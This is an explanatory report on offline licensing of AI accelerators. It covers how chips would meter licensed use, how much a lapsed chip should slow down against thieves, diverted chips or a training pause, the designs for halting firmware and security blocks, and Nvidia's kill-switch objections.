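# What an AI Chip Should Still Do When Its Operating License Lapses

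## Offline licensing and the options when a license runs out

Offline licensing is a proposed way to control the use of AI accelerators, the data center processors that train and run AI models. An accelerator works only while it holds a current digital license from some authority, perhaps a government regulator or the chip's manufacturer. The chip checks the license itself, without needing a network connection. The license lapses when it runs out and the owner has not loaded a valid replacement. The chip's lapsed mode is whatever it can still do after that.

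Much of the interest in offline licensing comes from US export controls on advanced chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, argued that a stolen or smuggled chip would be useless without fresh licenses, and that regulators could stop dangerous AI development by issuing no more of them. An expiring license suits this purpose better than a remote command because, as Petrie (2025) pointed out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without internet access. With offline licensing, the authority only has to stop issuing licenses. But a license can lapse on a university's chip because the renewal went astray, as well as on a thief's. How harsh the lapsed mode should be depends a good deal on which of these owners the designer has in mind.

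### License, meter and throttling action

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, divided offline licensing into three parts in 2024, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division. The license is a small signed file that grants a usage allowance, which is a certain amount of work or time. The meter is a counter on the chip that tracks use against the allowance. The throttling action is the restriction that applies when no valid license is present.

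Petrie's 2024 design meters use by counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits, rather than other quantities such as hours, energy, multiplications, or bytes moved to and from memory. All AI chips can count clock cycles, and the count closely tracks running time, which is easy to write rules about. But it measures work only roughly, because an accelerator waiting for data at full clock speed uses up its allowance as fast as a busy one.

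Petrie's example license has four elements. A device ID ties it to one chip, so an owner cannot unlock thousands of chips with a single file. A license number prevents reuse, because the chip accepts only numbers higher than any it has accepted before. The third element is an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles. The fourth is a cryptographic signature, which the regulator makes with a private key and the chip checks with the matching public key in its firmware (the low-level code that runs the device). If an owner edits the allowance, the signature no longer matches.

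How long 10^15 cycles last depends on the clock speed:

running time = allowance ÷ clock speed = 10^15 ÷ (1.5 × 10^9 per second) ≈ 667,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 days

At 2 gigahertz instead of 1.5, the same license lasts 5.8 days.

At start-up, the chip searches its permanent memory for a valid, unused license. If it finds one, it records the license number, adds the allowance to the meter and runs normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and searches again. Ideally, an owner can store several licenses in advance, so the lapse comes only when the last one is used up. Stored licenses delay the effect of a regulator's refusal to issue new ones, and Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof of use before they issue more. Powering the chip off forfeits the rest of the current allowance, so a power failure can bring a lapse forward.

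Hardware limits are another reason to make each license large. The safest place to record used license numbers is one-way memory, where a written bit can't be changed back, and Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this kind. If each license uses one bit, a chip on 7.7-day licenses needs about 240 bits over five years. Larger licenses would use fewer bits, but they would also lengthen the time between a regulator's decision and the license lapsing.

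Other versions add an expiry date. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, gives each license both a budget and an expiry date, and the device halts when the budget is used up or the date passes. The date stops owners from hoarding licenses indefinitely, but it requires a clock that the owner cannot turn back.

### The parts a restriction can act on

An accelerator is a large set of arithmetic units attached to fast memory. The units specialize in multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which makes up most of the computation in a neural network. A clock sets how fast they run. The memory sits in the same package as the processor and holds intermediate results and the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine the model's behavior. Smaller caches on the chip keep recently used data close to the arithmetic units.

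No single accelerator can train a frontier model, so the connections between chips matter as much as the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the layout of Nvidia's NVL72, a system that fills one or two data-center racks. Its 72 accelerators exchange data through nine switch units over NVLink, Nvidia's proprietary fast connection. Network cards connect these systems to each other over a slower "back-end" network of optical cables. A separate "front-end" network connects them to the internet and to shared storage, which holds saved copies of the model. Each accelerator also connects to its host, the ordinary processor that sends it programs and data.

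A designer can throttle any of these parts. O'Gara and colleagues, adapting a list by Kulp's group, matched several to the work that depends on them. Memory traffic carries weights, intermediate results and batches of training data. The host link carries training data and checkpoints, the saved states from which a job can resume. NVLink traffic comes from both training and inference spread over many chips. The list contains no part that only training uses, so it is hard to block training alone by throttling one of them.

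### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The chips repeatedly run a batch of text through the model, measure its errors, work out how each weight contributed to them, and adjust all the weights slightly. In the standard method, they combine their adjustments at every step, so large runs need fast links between chips. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, and Petrie and Aarne note that the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. With licenses like Petrie's example and chips running at 1.5 gigahertz, a run of that length would use seven licenses per chip, or 112,000 in total. If a regulator stopped renewing them during the run, the chips' licenses would expire before it finished.

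Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, a grader scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which for the hardware is the same operation as ordinary use of the model. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, soon after OpenAI's first reasoning models, that it was unclear how much such methods would change the allocation of computing in AI development. This allocation matters for the lapsed mode because a restriction designed around pre-training could leave much of reinforcement learning untouched.

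Inference means running a trained model to produce output without changing its weights. It has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. A small model can run on one accelerator, but the largest need several connected by fast links.

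Only training changes a model's weights, but the chip's circuits multiply matrices during both training and inference, so the two are much harder to distinguish at the circuit level. Software that monitors power draw, network traffic and memory use can often tell them apart. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that this works only while the two workloads look different, and that they may become more alike.

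### Four kinds of lapsed mode

A chip whose license has lapsed can be limited in four broad ways. It can stop completely. It can keep doing every kind of work, but more slowly. It can keep its full speed but lose its fast links to other chips, or to all chips outside a small fixed group called a pod. Or it can keep serving existing models while its hardware or firmware prevents it from training new ones.

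Authors disagree on what a chip with an offline license should do when the license runs out, and several leave the matter open. Petrie's 2024 design is the strictest kind. Without a valid license, the chip completes no computation and only reports that it needs one. His 2025 design does the same with thousands of small circuits, each of which blocks an essential function when its allowance runs out. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, likewise describes a security module that would block an unlicensed chip from operating. The RAND paper that introduced the three-part scheme is milder. According to Ansari, its chips fall back to 1% of their computational performance. O'Gara and colleagues allow either a shutdown or reduced capacity, and add that the restriction could apply to just one function, such as memory transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for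 Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI development, mentions "automatic shutdowns or severe slowdowns" without choosing between them.

Some of this disagreement comes from different purposes. Petrie wanted the simplest mechanism that a manufacturer could deliver quickly, and wrote that his aim was to enable or disable chips, with finer controls left for a later firmware update. That is reasonable against a smuggler, who has no legitimate work to protect. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) argues for something gentler, because a full shutdown also disables harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. The paper deals with an AI system that misbehaves while it runs, but the objection also applies to an honest owner whose renewal is late.

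Much less has been written about limiting a chip's links or restricting it to inference when its license lapses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing and, as a separate mechanism, a standing limit on chip-to-chip links that caps the size of a cluster. Applying that limit only when a license expires would combine the two proposals. Ansari collected 20 hardware mechanisms from the literature, and none of them is an inference-only mode.

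### How much of this exists

No publicly documented AI accelerator enforces an offline license today. Ansari rated each of the 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that functional prototypes or production systems exist, and "near-term" that the work left is engineering with no fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, while a "speculative" one is only a concept. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious assessment. These are the ratings that bear on offline licensing:

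| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic licensing and attestation | Near-term if built on existing commercial security features; requires R&D to withstand determined attackers |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term through outside equipment; speculative inside the chip |
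| Licensing of large training runs | Currently deployable as a reporting duty; requires R&D if hardware is to enforce it |

Other authors have been more optimistic about the timetable. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year. CNAS estimated that developing adequately secure hardware would take 18 months to four years. The two estimates assume different opponents, so they conflict less than they seem to. Firmware can stop a customer who merely declines to renew, but Petrie concedes that without hardware changes his design is open to physical attack. CNAS's estimate is for hardware that can hold off a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

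Nvidia's H100 already has some of what offline licensing needs. It checks that its firmware is genuine before it starts, and blocks a return to older versions. It also counts operations, memory accesses and link traffic, and these counters could serve as a meter. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter when the owner is hostile, because engineers built them for debugging and anyone can reach them through firmware interfaces.

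The commercial precedent these authors cite most often is Intel On Demand, which sold buyers of Intel's Xeon server processors licenses to unlock extra features. The processors still worked without a license, so this is a precedent for withholding some functions, not for shutting down a chip. Intel has since dropped the program without announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The project's public code was archived in November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the current Xeon 6 processors do not include the feature. Intel more likely dropped the program because customers disliked it than because of a technical failure, which neither article suggests.

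The evidence on throttling is also preliminary. Ma and colleagues tested their restrictions on caches, memory and clocks by running inference workloads on a software simulation of an Nvidia A100, an accelerator from 2020. They did not build a chip or test training.

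## Setting the target: how much a lapsed chip must lose

How much speed a chip must lose when its license lapses depends on the purpose of the limit, since a tenth of normal speed may be far too slow for one purpose and far too fast for another. The useful measure is the residual rate, r, the fraction of its normal training speed that a chip keeps in its lapsed mode.

### Four purposes

Thieves want to use stolen chips or resell them. To make theft pointless, the lapsed mode has to destroy a chip's value for every kind of work, because a stolen chip that can't train models but can still serve them at full speed is worth a good deal.

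Diverted chips are chips that a lawful buyer passes on to someone barred by export rules. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If the final buyer is a large company or a government with many other chips, the aim is to stop the diverted ones from adding much to its total.

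A pause in frontier training is a different problem, because the authority would also stop renewing licenses for law-abiding companies, and those companies run services many people depend on. A designer therefore needs two targets, a low residual rate for training and a high rate for inference.

Licenses will also lapse by mistake, for instance when a clerk enters the wrong device ID. In that case nobody wants the chip to lose anything, so the best lapsed mode is the one that does the least damage until someone corrects the error. Nothing on the chip distinguishes this lapse from the other three.

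### The training-time formula

Training a model takes a total number of arithmetic operations, C. Developers often keep this number secret, but Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) explains how Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware. Epoch multiplies the number of chips, the length of the run in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice. Utilization is below 100% partly because chips wait for memory and for each other.

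Solving for the length of the run, and adding the residual rate, gives:

T = C ÷ (N × p × u × r)

T is the training time in seconds, N the number of chips, p each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and u the utilization. A licensed chip has r = 1.

For a worked example, take a run of 5×10^26 operations, which is roughly what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Suppose the owner has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and reaches 40% utilization:

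T = 5×10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1) = 1.25×10^7 seconds ≈ 145 days

Grok 4 no longer holds the record. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, gives nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That doubles every training time:

| Residual rate r | Run of 5×10^26 operations | Run of 10^27 operations |
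|---|---|---|
| 100% (licensed) | 145 days | 289 days |
| 50% | 289 days | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 4 years | 7.9 years |
| 1% | 40 years | 79 years |

These times depend on the assumed fleet size, chip speed and training compute. A fleet of 100,000 chips is realistic, since PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000. But those chips were newer than the H100. Even an H100 reaches about 2×10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and a developer who trained that way would halve the times in the table. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts another recent model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3×10^27 operations, which would lengthen the times in the last column by 30%.

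Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* describes training runs of more than a year as unlikely under current conditions. Algorithms and chips improve during a long run, so a developer who starts later can overtake it. If a year is the limit, even r = 50% would put a run of 10^27 operations out of reach for the owner in the example.

The owner could instead train a smaller model. At r = 1%, the same chips can still perform 10^25 operations in the same 289 days. Epoch AI finds that the computation in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a residual rate of 1% puts an owner about 2.9 years behind the frontier in computation, 10% about 1.4 years, and 50% about five months. For a developer who adapts, this lag probably describes the effect of the restriction better than the 79 years needed to finish the original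 run at 1%.

### Large fleets offset throttling

The formula multiplies N by r, so an owner can make up for slow chips by using more of them. A million chips at 1% of full speed do as much work as 10,000 at full speed.

Fleets are now large enough for this to matter. The largest data center Epoch AI lists, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At r = 1%, it would still match 7,000 of them. With the speed and utilization assumed above, it could perform 10^25 operations in about six weeks. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more operations than that.

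Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, measured data center capacity in training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In December 2025 the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs a month, so at 1% of that capacity it could complete about one every five months. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027, and 1% of that is more than two a month.

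A company can also pool its sites. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by then, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, so OpenAI's share would be roughly two to three million. Throttled to 1%, those chips would match 20,000 to 30,000 at full speed and could finish a run of 10^27 operations in roughly 2.6 to 4 years. This is an extreme case, because OpenAI would have to give up all its other work and connect many distant sites. Still, a regulator who chose r = 1% because of the 79 years in the table would have overestimated the time the largest developers need by a factor of 20 to 30.

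To avoid this, the designer can start from the shortest acceptable training time and solve for r:

r = C ÷ (N × p × u × T)

Suppose a training run of 10^27 operations should take at least ten years. An owner of 100,000 chips must then be limited to less than about 8% of full speed, and an owner of 2.5 million to less than about 0.3%. No restriction is necessary for a thief with 1,000 chips, who would need 79 years even at full speed. Small thefts don't threaten frontier training, so the reason to disable stolen chips is to remove the incentive to steal them.

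Diverted chips fall in between. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power supply. At that price, $3 billion would buy 60,000 H100s, and probably more, since chips alone cost less than a finished data center. With a license, 60,000 chips could finish a run of 10^27 operations in 1.3 years. At r = 10% they would need 13 years, and the buyer would pay ten times as much for each unit of computing. They would also add very little to a large buyer's stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November *Epoch Brief* that about 10% of global AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to China, which is perhaps two million H100-equivalents. At r = 10%, the diverted chips would add the equivalent of 6,000 H100s.

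Fleets also grow. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. An owner whose fleet grew that fast would make up for a hundredfold slowdown in just under four years, even if every new chip were throttled too. Bogaart and colleagues report slower recent growth, with quarterly additions rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, making up for the slowdown would take about five years. A long pause therefore needs a limit on how many chips each owner can acquire, as well as a low residual rate.

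### Better algorithms shorten the delay

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, so C falls for a given level of capability. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* uses a rate of 1.7 times a year, from an older Epoch AI analysis. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 operations today would need about 5.9×10^26 next year.

An owner facing a 79-year run would therefore do better to wait. If the owner waits w years before starting, the total time until the model is finished is:

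w + 79 ÷ 1.7^w

At first, each extra month of waiting shortens the run by much more than a month. The best time to start is when another month of waiting would shorten it by only a month, which happens once the run is down to 1 ÷ ln(1.7), or about 1.9 years. The owner reaches that point after about seven years, and so has the model in about nine years instead of 79.

The rate of 1.7 is dated and may be too low for 2026, so the next table also shows the result for an illustrative threefold improvement each year. All figures are for 100,000 chips and a model that would take 10^27 operations today.

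| Residual rate r | No progress | 1.7 times a year | 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 10% | 7.9 years | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 1% | 79 years | 8.9 years | 5.0 years |

Stricter throttling adds little delay. Cutting r from 10% to 1% adds 4.3 years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and about two at the faster one. If the owner's fleet also grew 3.3-fold each year, the model would be ready in about three and a half years at r = 1%, even with the slower algorithmic progress.

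A residual rate built permanently into the hardware is hard to choose. Over five years, progress of 1.7 times a year reduces C by a factor of 14. For a chip to be as limited after five years as r = 10% makes it today, its rate would have to be about 0.7% from the start. That is much harsher than necessary for an owner whose license lapses in the first year.

### Electricity and floor space

A slow chip still takes up space and uses power, and below some speed it costs more to run than its work is worth. New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, or 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Suppose that electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that an hour of H100 computing sells for $2, and that a slowed chip draws as much power as before. Power then costs just under 10 cents an hour. A chip at r = 1% earns 2 cents an hour, so it loses money. The break-even point is a little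 under 5%.

The speed at which a throttled chip breaks even depends heavily on how it is throttled. If the method also cuts power use to a fifth, the chip breaks even at about 1% of its full speed. Rent, cooling equipment and staff raise that figure, because their costs don't fall with the chip's speed. A thief or a commercial buyer might therefore have no use for a chip that keeps a few percent of its speed, although it could still be worth something for parts.

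Governments are harder to deter in this way. Epoch AI's estimates of the emissions from training Grok 4 are quite uncertain, but they imply that the run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Chips at r = 1% that drew full power would use a hundred times as much for the same run, which would cost about $1.9 billion at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A state that badly wanted the model could afford that. Space and power supply might be a greater obstacle. A million throttled chips would need about 1.6 gigawatts to do what 10,000 licensed chips do with 16 megawatts, and a site that large is hard to hide.

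### The 100-times benchmark

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) comes closest to setting a published target. They propose limiting the links between groups of chips so that large training runs become prohibitively slow, and give "100x longer" as an example of how slow that might be. For comparison, they note that training would take roughly ten times as long if chips spent about 60 seconds exchanging updates after every 6-second training step. They don't derive the figure of 100 or argue for it over alternatives.

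They were writing about a treaty between governments such as the United States and China, which would not involve licenses. They expected well-resourced states to try to cheat, and set their example limit to account for training methods that need much less communication than usual. So the factor of 100 should still hold after the owner has switched to the best available method. For a lapsed chip, it corresponds to r = 1%, which is also the level that chips in the RAND scheme fall back to, according to Ansari.

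Ansari separates adversaries into commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states, and the benchmark does not work equally well against all of them. It is more than enough to keep a smuggling network's customer from training a frontier model. A customer with 60,000 diverted chips would have the equivalent of 600, and even a tenfold slowdown would probably make the chips a bad purchase. The benchmark is the wrong measure against theft because it covers only training. Scher and Thiergart wanted inference to continue at a useful speed, and a chip that can do that keeps much of its resale value.

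For a pause, that same feature is an advantage because services could continue. But the factor of 100 holds back an owner of 100,000 chips for years and the largest developers for much less time. In the treaty Scher and Thiergart had in mind, inspectors would also count chips and check how data centers use them. A license scheme that used the same factor without the inspections would be weaker.

If a clerical error makes a license lapse for ten days in the middle of a training run, slowing everything a hundredfold (r = 1%) is almost the same as a shutdown. The owner loses 9.9 days of work, compared with five days at r = 50%. The 50% rate adds little risk over so short a period. Even a dishonest owner of 100,000 chips who faked the error would gain only five days' worth of normal training, less than 2% of a run of 10^27 operations. The risk grows with the length of the lapse, so a rate that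 is safe for ten days may be much too high for a year.

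## Halting the chip completely

A full halt sets the residual rate to zero. An owner can't make up for it with more chips or better algorithms, because the combined speed of any number of halted chips is still zero. The designer doesn't have to choose a rate, but still has to decide which part of the chip enforces the halt and what a halted chip can still do.

### A license check at start-up

A designer could enforce a halt by adding a license check to the start-up sequence, where an H100 already verifies its firmware. In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed chips, was planning rules that would keep AI chips from booting unless they were properly licensed under export controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

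If a chip checks its license only at start-up, its owner can keep using it after the license lapses by leaving it running. To prevent this, the chip also needs a meter that stops it when its allowance is used up. A chip without a valid license still has to start its firmware so that it can read a new license, but it must not accept work.

### Firmware that blocks computation

Petrie's 2024 design works this way. Once the chip has verified its firmware, the license check runs in four steps:

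1. The firmware searches permanent memory for a license that passes four tests. The device ID must match the chip, the license number must be higher than any used before, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature must match the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects it from changes.
2. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message asking for more and completes no computation until it receives a valid one.
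3. If a license passes, the firmware records its number as used and then adds its allowance to the meter.
4. While the chip works, the meter counts down clock cycles. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

In step 3, the recording comes first because an owner who received the allowance and then blocked the recording could use the same license again.

These steps don't depend on what the chip is computing, so Petrie thinks the design is probably simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other workloads.

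The weakness is that one body of firmware makes the whole decision. It must keep comparing the meter with the allowance, and an attacker may find a way to run work without triggering that comparison. Petrie suggests tying the check to operations that happen constantly and are hard to turn off. He says only that the defense against attacks on the halting mechanism itself depends on the implementation. Another weakness is that if the manufacturer ever signs a flawed release, any chip that has not updated to a later version can run that release indefinitely.

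Some chips may lack secure memory for recording used licenses. Petrie proposes that such a chip create a new request containing random data at each start-up, for the regulator to sign. An old license then fails because it was issued for an earlier request.

### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's 2025 design uses the same idea, but moves the decision from firmware into thousands of security blocks, which are circuits spread across the chip. Each block performs a small function that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or sending a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1.

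To get a license, the block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The owner passes the nonce to the authority, which signs a license valid for that nonce alone. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and raises its allowance. Each operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip stays halted until it receives licenses.

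The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and the random number generator needs fewer than 100. At four transistors per gate, a block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Repeating the blocks makes the chip harder to unlock. An attacker who would normally need to find only one weakness has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits packed next to them, and then do the same on the next chip. Petrie would also mix several kinds of block, some of which use no public-key cryptography, so that a single discovery doesn't unlock the whole chip. His main aim is to protect fleets of 10,000 chips or more against a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. Stopping a government that works on the chips openly is a more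 ambitious goal. The design has no prototype.

Licensing every block separately creates a lot of traffic. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses per block per day. A million chips would then need 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second, and 10,000 blocks per chip would require ten times as many. The chips must also send out their nonces, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits each come to 160 kilobytes. He expects some operators to worry that a channel for nonces could also leak data, especially in data centers with no outside network connection.

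Power cuts are a bigger problem with security blocks than in the 2024 design, where an owner can keep spare licenses in the chip's permanent memory. The allowance disappears when the power goes off, and each license must match a new nonce, so every chip in the building needs a reply from the authority before it can work again. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup when the network fails. Long licenses help during a network failure, but a power cut still erases the remaining allowance.

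### What a halted chip must still do

Even a "complete" halt has to leave part of the chip running. In both of Petrie's designs, a halted chip can still request and accept a license, which requires its link to the host, a small controller and the circuits that check signatures. The 2025 design adds logic that collects nonces from the blocks and delivers licenses to them. Petrie suggests running this logic on a small processor within the chip. The logic needs little protection because the blocks' security doesn't depend on anything outside them.

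The license path must not depend on any function that a security block can switch off. Petrie wants several blocks on every path for computation or data, so that an attacker can't route work around them. The license path has to be an exception, so it should be too slow to be useful for anything else. A mistake here would show up early, because every allowance is zero at power-on and the first license still has to get through.

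Petrie's designs don't cover some further requirements that follow from how accelerators work. Temperature sensors, voltage control and cooling control should keep running, because a halted chip still draws some power and may sit beside others at full load. Halting many chips at once would also disturb the power supply. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws 160 megawatts at 1.6 kilowatts each, the New Carlisle figure, and most of that load would disappear at once if all the licenses expired together. The authority could prevent this by staggering the expiry times.

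The error message should give the reason for the halt, since an operator who sees an unresponsive chip will first suspect a hardware fault. If the message reads "license issued for another device", someone can correct a clerk's typing error before anyone ships the chip back for repair.

Reading out memory is optional but valuable. The memory beside the processor holds the current state of a job, and loses it without power and constant refreshing. If a halted chip keeps refreshing this memory and lets the host copy it, the owner can save the job after the lapse. Copying involves no arithmetic, so it doesn't help the owner train any further. The data can still leave the chip if the security blocks control only arithmetic, but not if they control the switches that carry data, as in Petrie's simplest example.

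### Blocks that run out at different times

A chip with one meter stops all at once, but one with 10,000 separate counters may stop block by block. In Petrie's design each block counts its own operations, and some parts of a chip perform more operations than others. Petrie doesn't discuss the order in which blocks run out, so the following analysis of his design is not a published result.

Suppose every block receives an allowance of 10^15 operations, and the busiest block performs 1.5 billion a second. That block uses up its allowance in 7.7 days. A block that performs 10% fewer operations a second lasts 8.6 days, more than 20 hours longer. Even a 0.1% difference leaves a gap of 11 minutes, enough for over 100 training steps of 6 seconds each.

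The chip's behavior during the gap depends on how an expired block behaves. If an expired switch stops passing data, the circuits that need the data wait for it and the chip hangs, which is inconvenient but does no lasting harm. If an expired adder outputs zeros or repeats its last result, the rest of the chip keeps computing with the wrong numbers.

A chip that produces wrong numbers is as useless to a thief as one that halts, and Petrie relies on this when he argues that a fault in any part of the chip spoils the whole computation. But wrong numbers harm an honest owner more than a halt would. In a training run, one chip's errors can spread to every copy of the model when the chips combine their adjustments, and any checkpoint saved after the first block expired is suspect. A chip that serves a model might give users wrong answers with no sign that anything had failed.

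The blocks' counters can also diverge long before a lapse. Petrie suggests that a block reset its counter if it detects tampering with the supply voltage, so a false alarm could leave one block at zero while thousands of others keep working. A renewal might also reach all but one of 10,000 blocks.

To stop cleanly, the chip has to finish its current operation and take no more work while every block still has some allowance. The small processor that handles licenses could watch the lowest counter and stop the chip this way when that counter falls below a reserve. Before work resumes, the processor would check that every block has received its new license. None of this logic needs to be tamper-proof, because it protects the owner and not the authority. An owner who disabled it would gain only some extra hours of work that nobody could trust. As a backup, an expired block should withhold its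 output rather than emit a false value, so that the chip hangs if the early stop fails.

The blocks could instead all count clock cycles, so that their counts run out almost together, but an attacker could then try to deceive them all by interfering with their shared clock signal. Petrie also recommends randomizing the timing of security checks, so that no single disturbance hits every block during its check. The risk of a shared clock and the benefit of randomized checks are both reasons to keep the blocks independent and coordinate the stop outside them.

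### What a full halt gains and costs

The great advantage of a halt is that it requires no judgment about workloads. Pre-training, reinforcement learning and methods not yet invented all need arithmetic, so an owner gains nothing by disguising one as another. A halt is also easy to test. An inspector can give an unlicensed chip a few ordinary tasks and should get no results, whereas testing a 1% limit takes careful measurement across many kinds of work. A halt also protects against theft better than any other lapsed mode.

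Halting the chips also harms people who use them for other work, such as answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. At $2 per H100-hour, a mistaken lapse across 100,000 chips wastes $4.8 million of computing time a day, and the services that depend on those chips may be worth far more. Mistakenly halting even one chip can be expensive if it stalls a job running on thousands of others.

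A full halt also gives the licensing authority the most leverage. The authority can shut down a company's services by not answering a request, without issuing an order or proving a violation. An accident or attack could have the same effect. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

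He also suggests that several independent parties sign each license, so that no thief or single regulator can issue one alone. This protects against improper licenses but makes refusals easier. In an example Petrie gave in 2024, two-thirds of the regulators must sign, so any group of more than a third can halt everyone's chips by withholding their signatures. Such a refusal would do less damage if the lapsed mode were milder than a complete halt.

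### The kill-switch dispute

Nvidia objects to the whole idea. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over its H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the regulators cited claims by American experts that the chip could track users' locations or let someone disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. About a week later it published a blog post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

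Nvidia argued in its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in off switch is a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit and a single point of failure. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and its existence undermined users' trust. Nvidia also noted that its processors run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and compared a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps.

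The post criticized switches that work remotely and without the owner's knowledge or consent. Offline licensing needs no remote signal, and an owner can know the terms before buying, so the charge of secrecy doesn't apply. The parking-brake objection still applies, because a brake that locks every week unless the dealer supplies a code leaves the dealer just as much in control. The concern about a single point of failure is also fair. Thousands of security blocks make a chip harder to tamper with, but they may all depend on the same signing keys. Petrie would use different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage but not remove the problem.

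CSIS adds the commercial objection that foreign customers who fear American control may buy elsewhere, much as some European governments reconsidered the F-35 fighter jet partly over its embedded software. The H20 affair suggests that even unproven claims can raise that fear, since they led Beijing to summon Nvidia. A chip that openly stopped working without an American license would give buyers a much stronger reason to worry.

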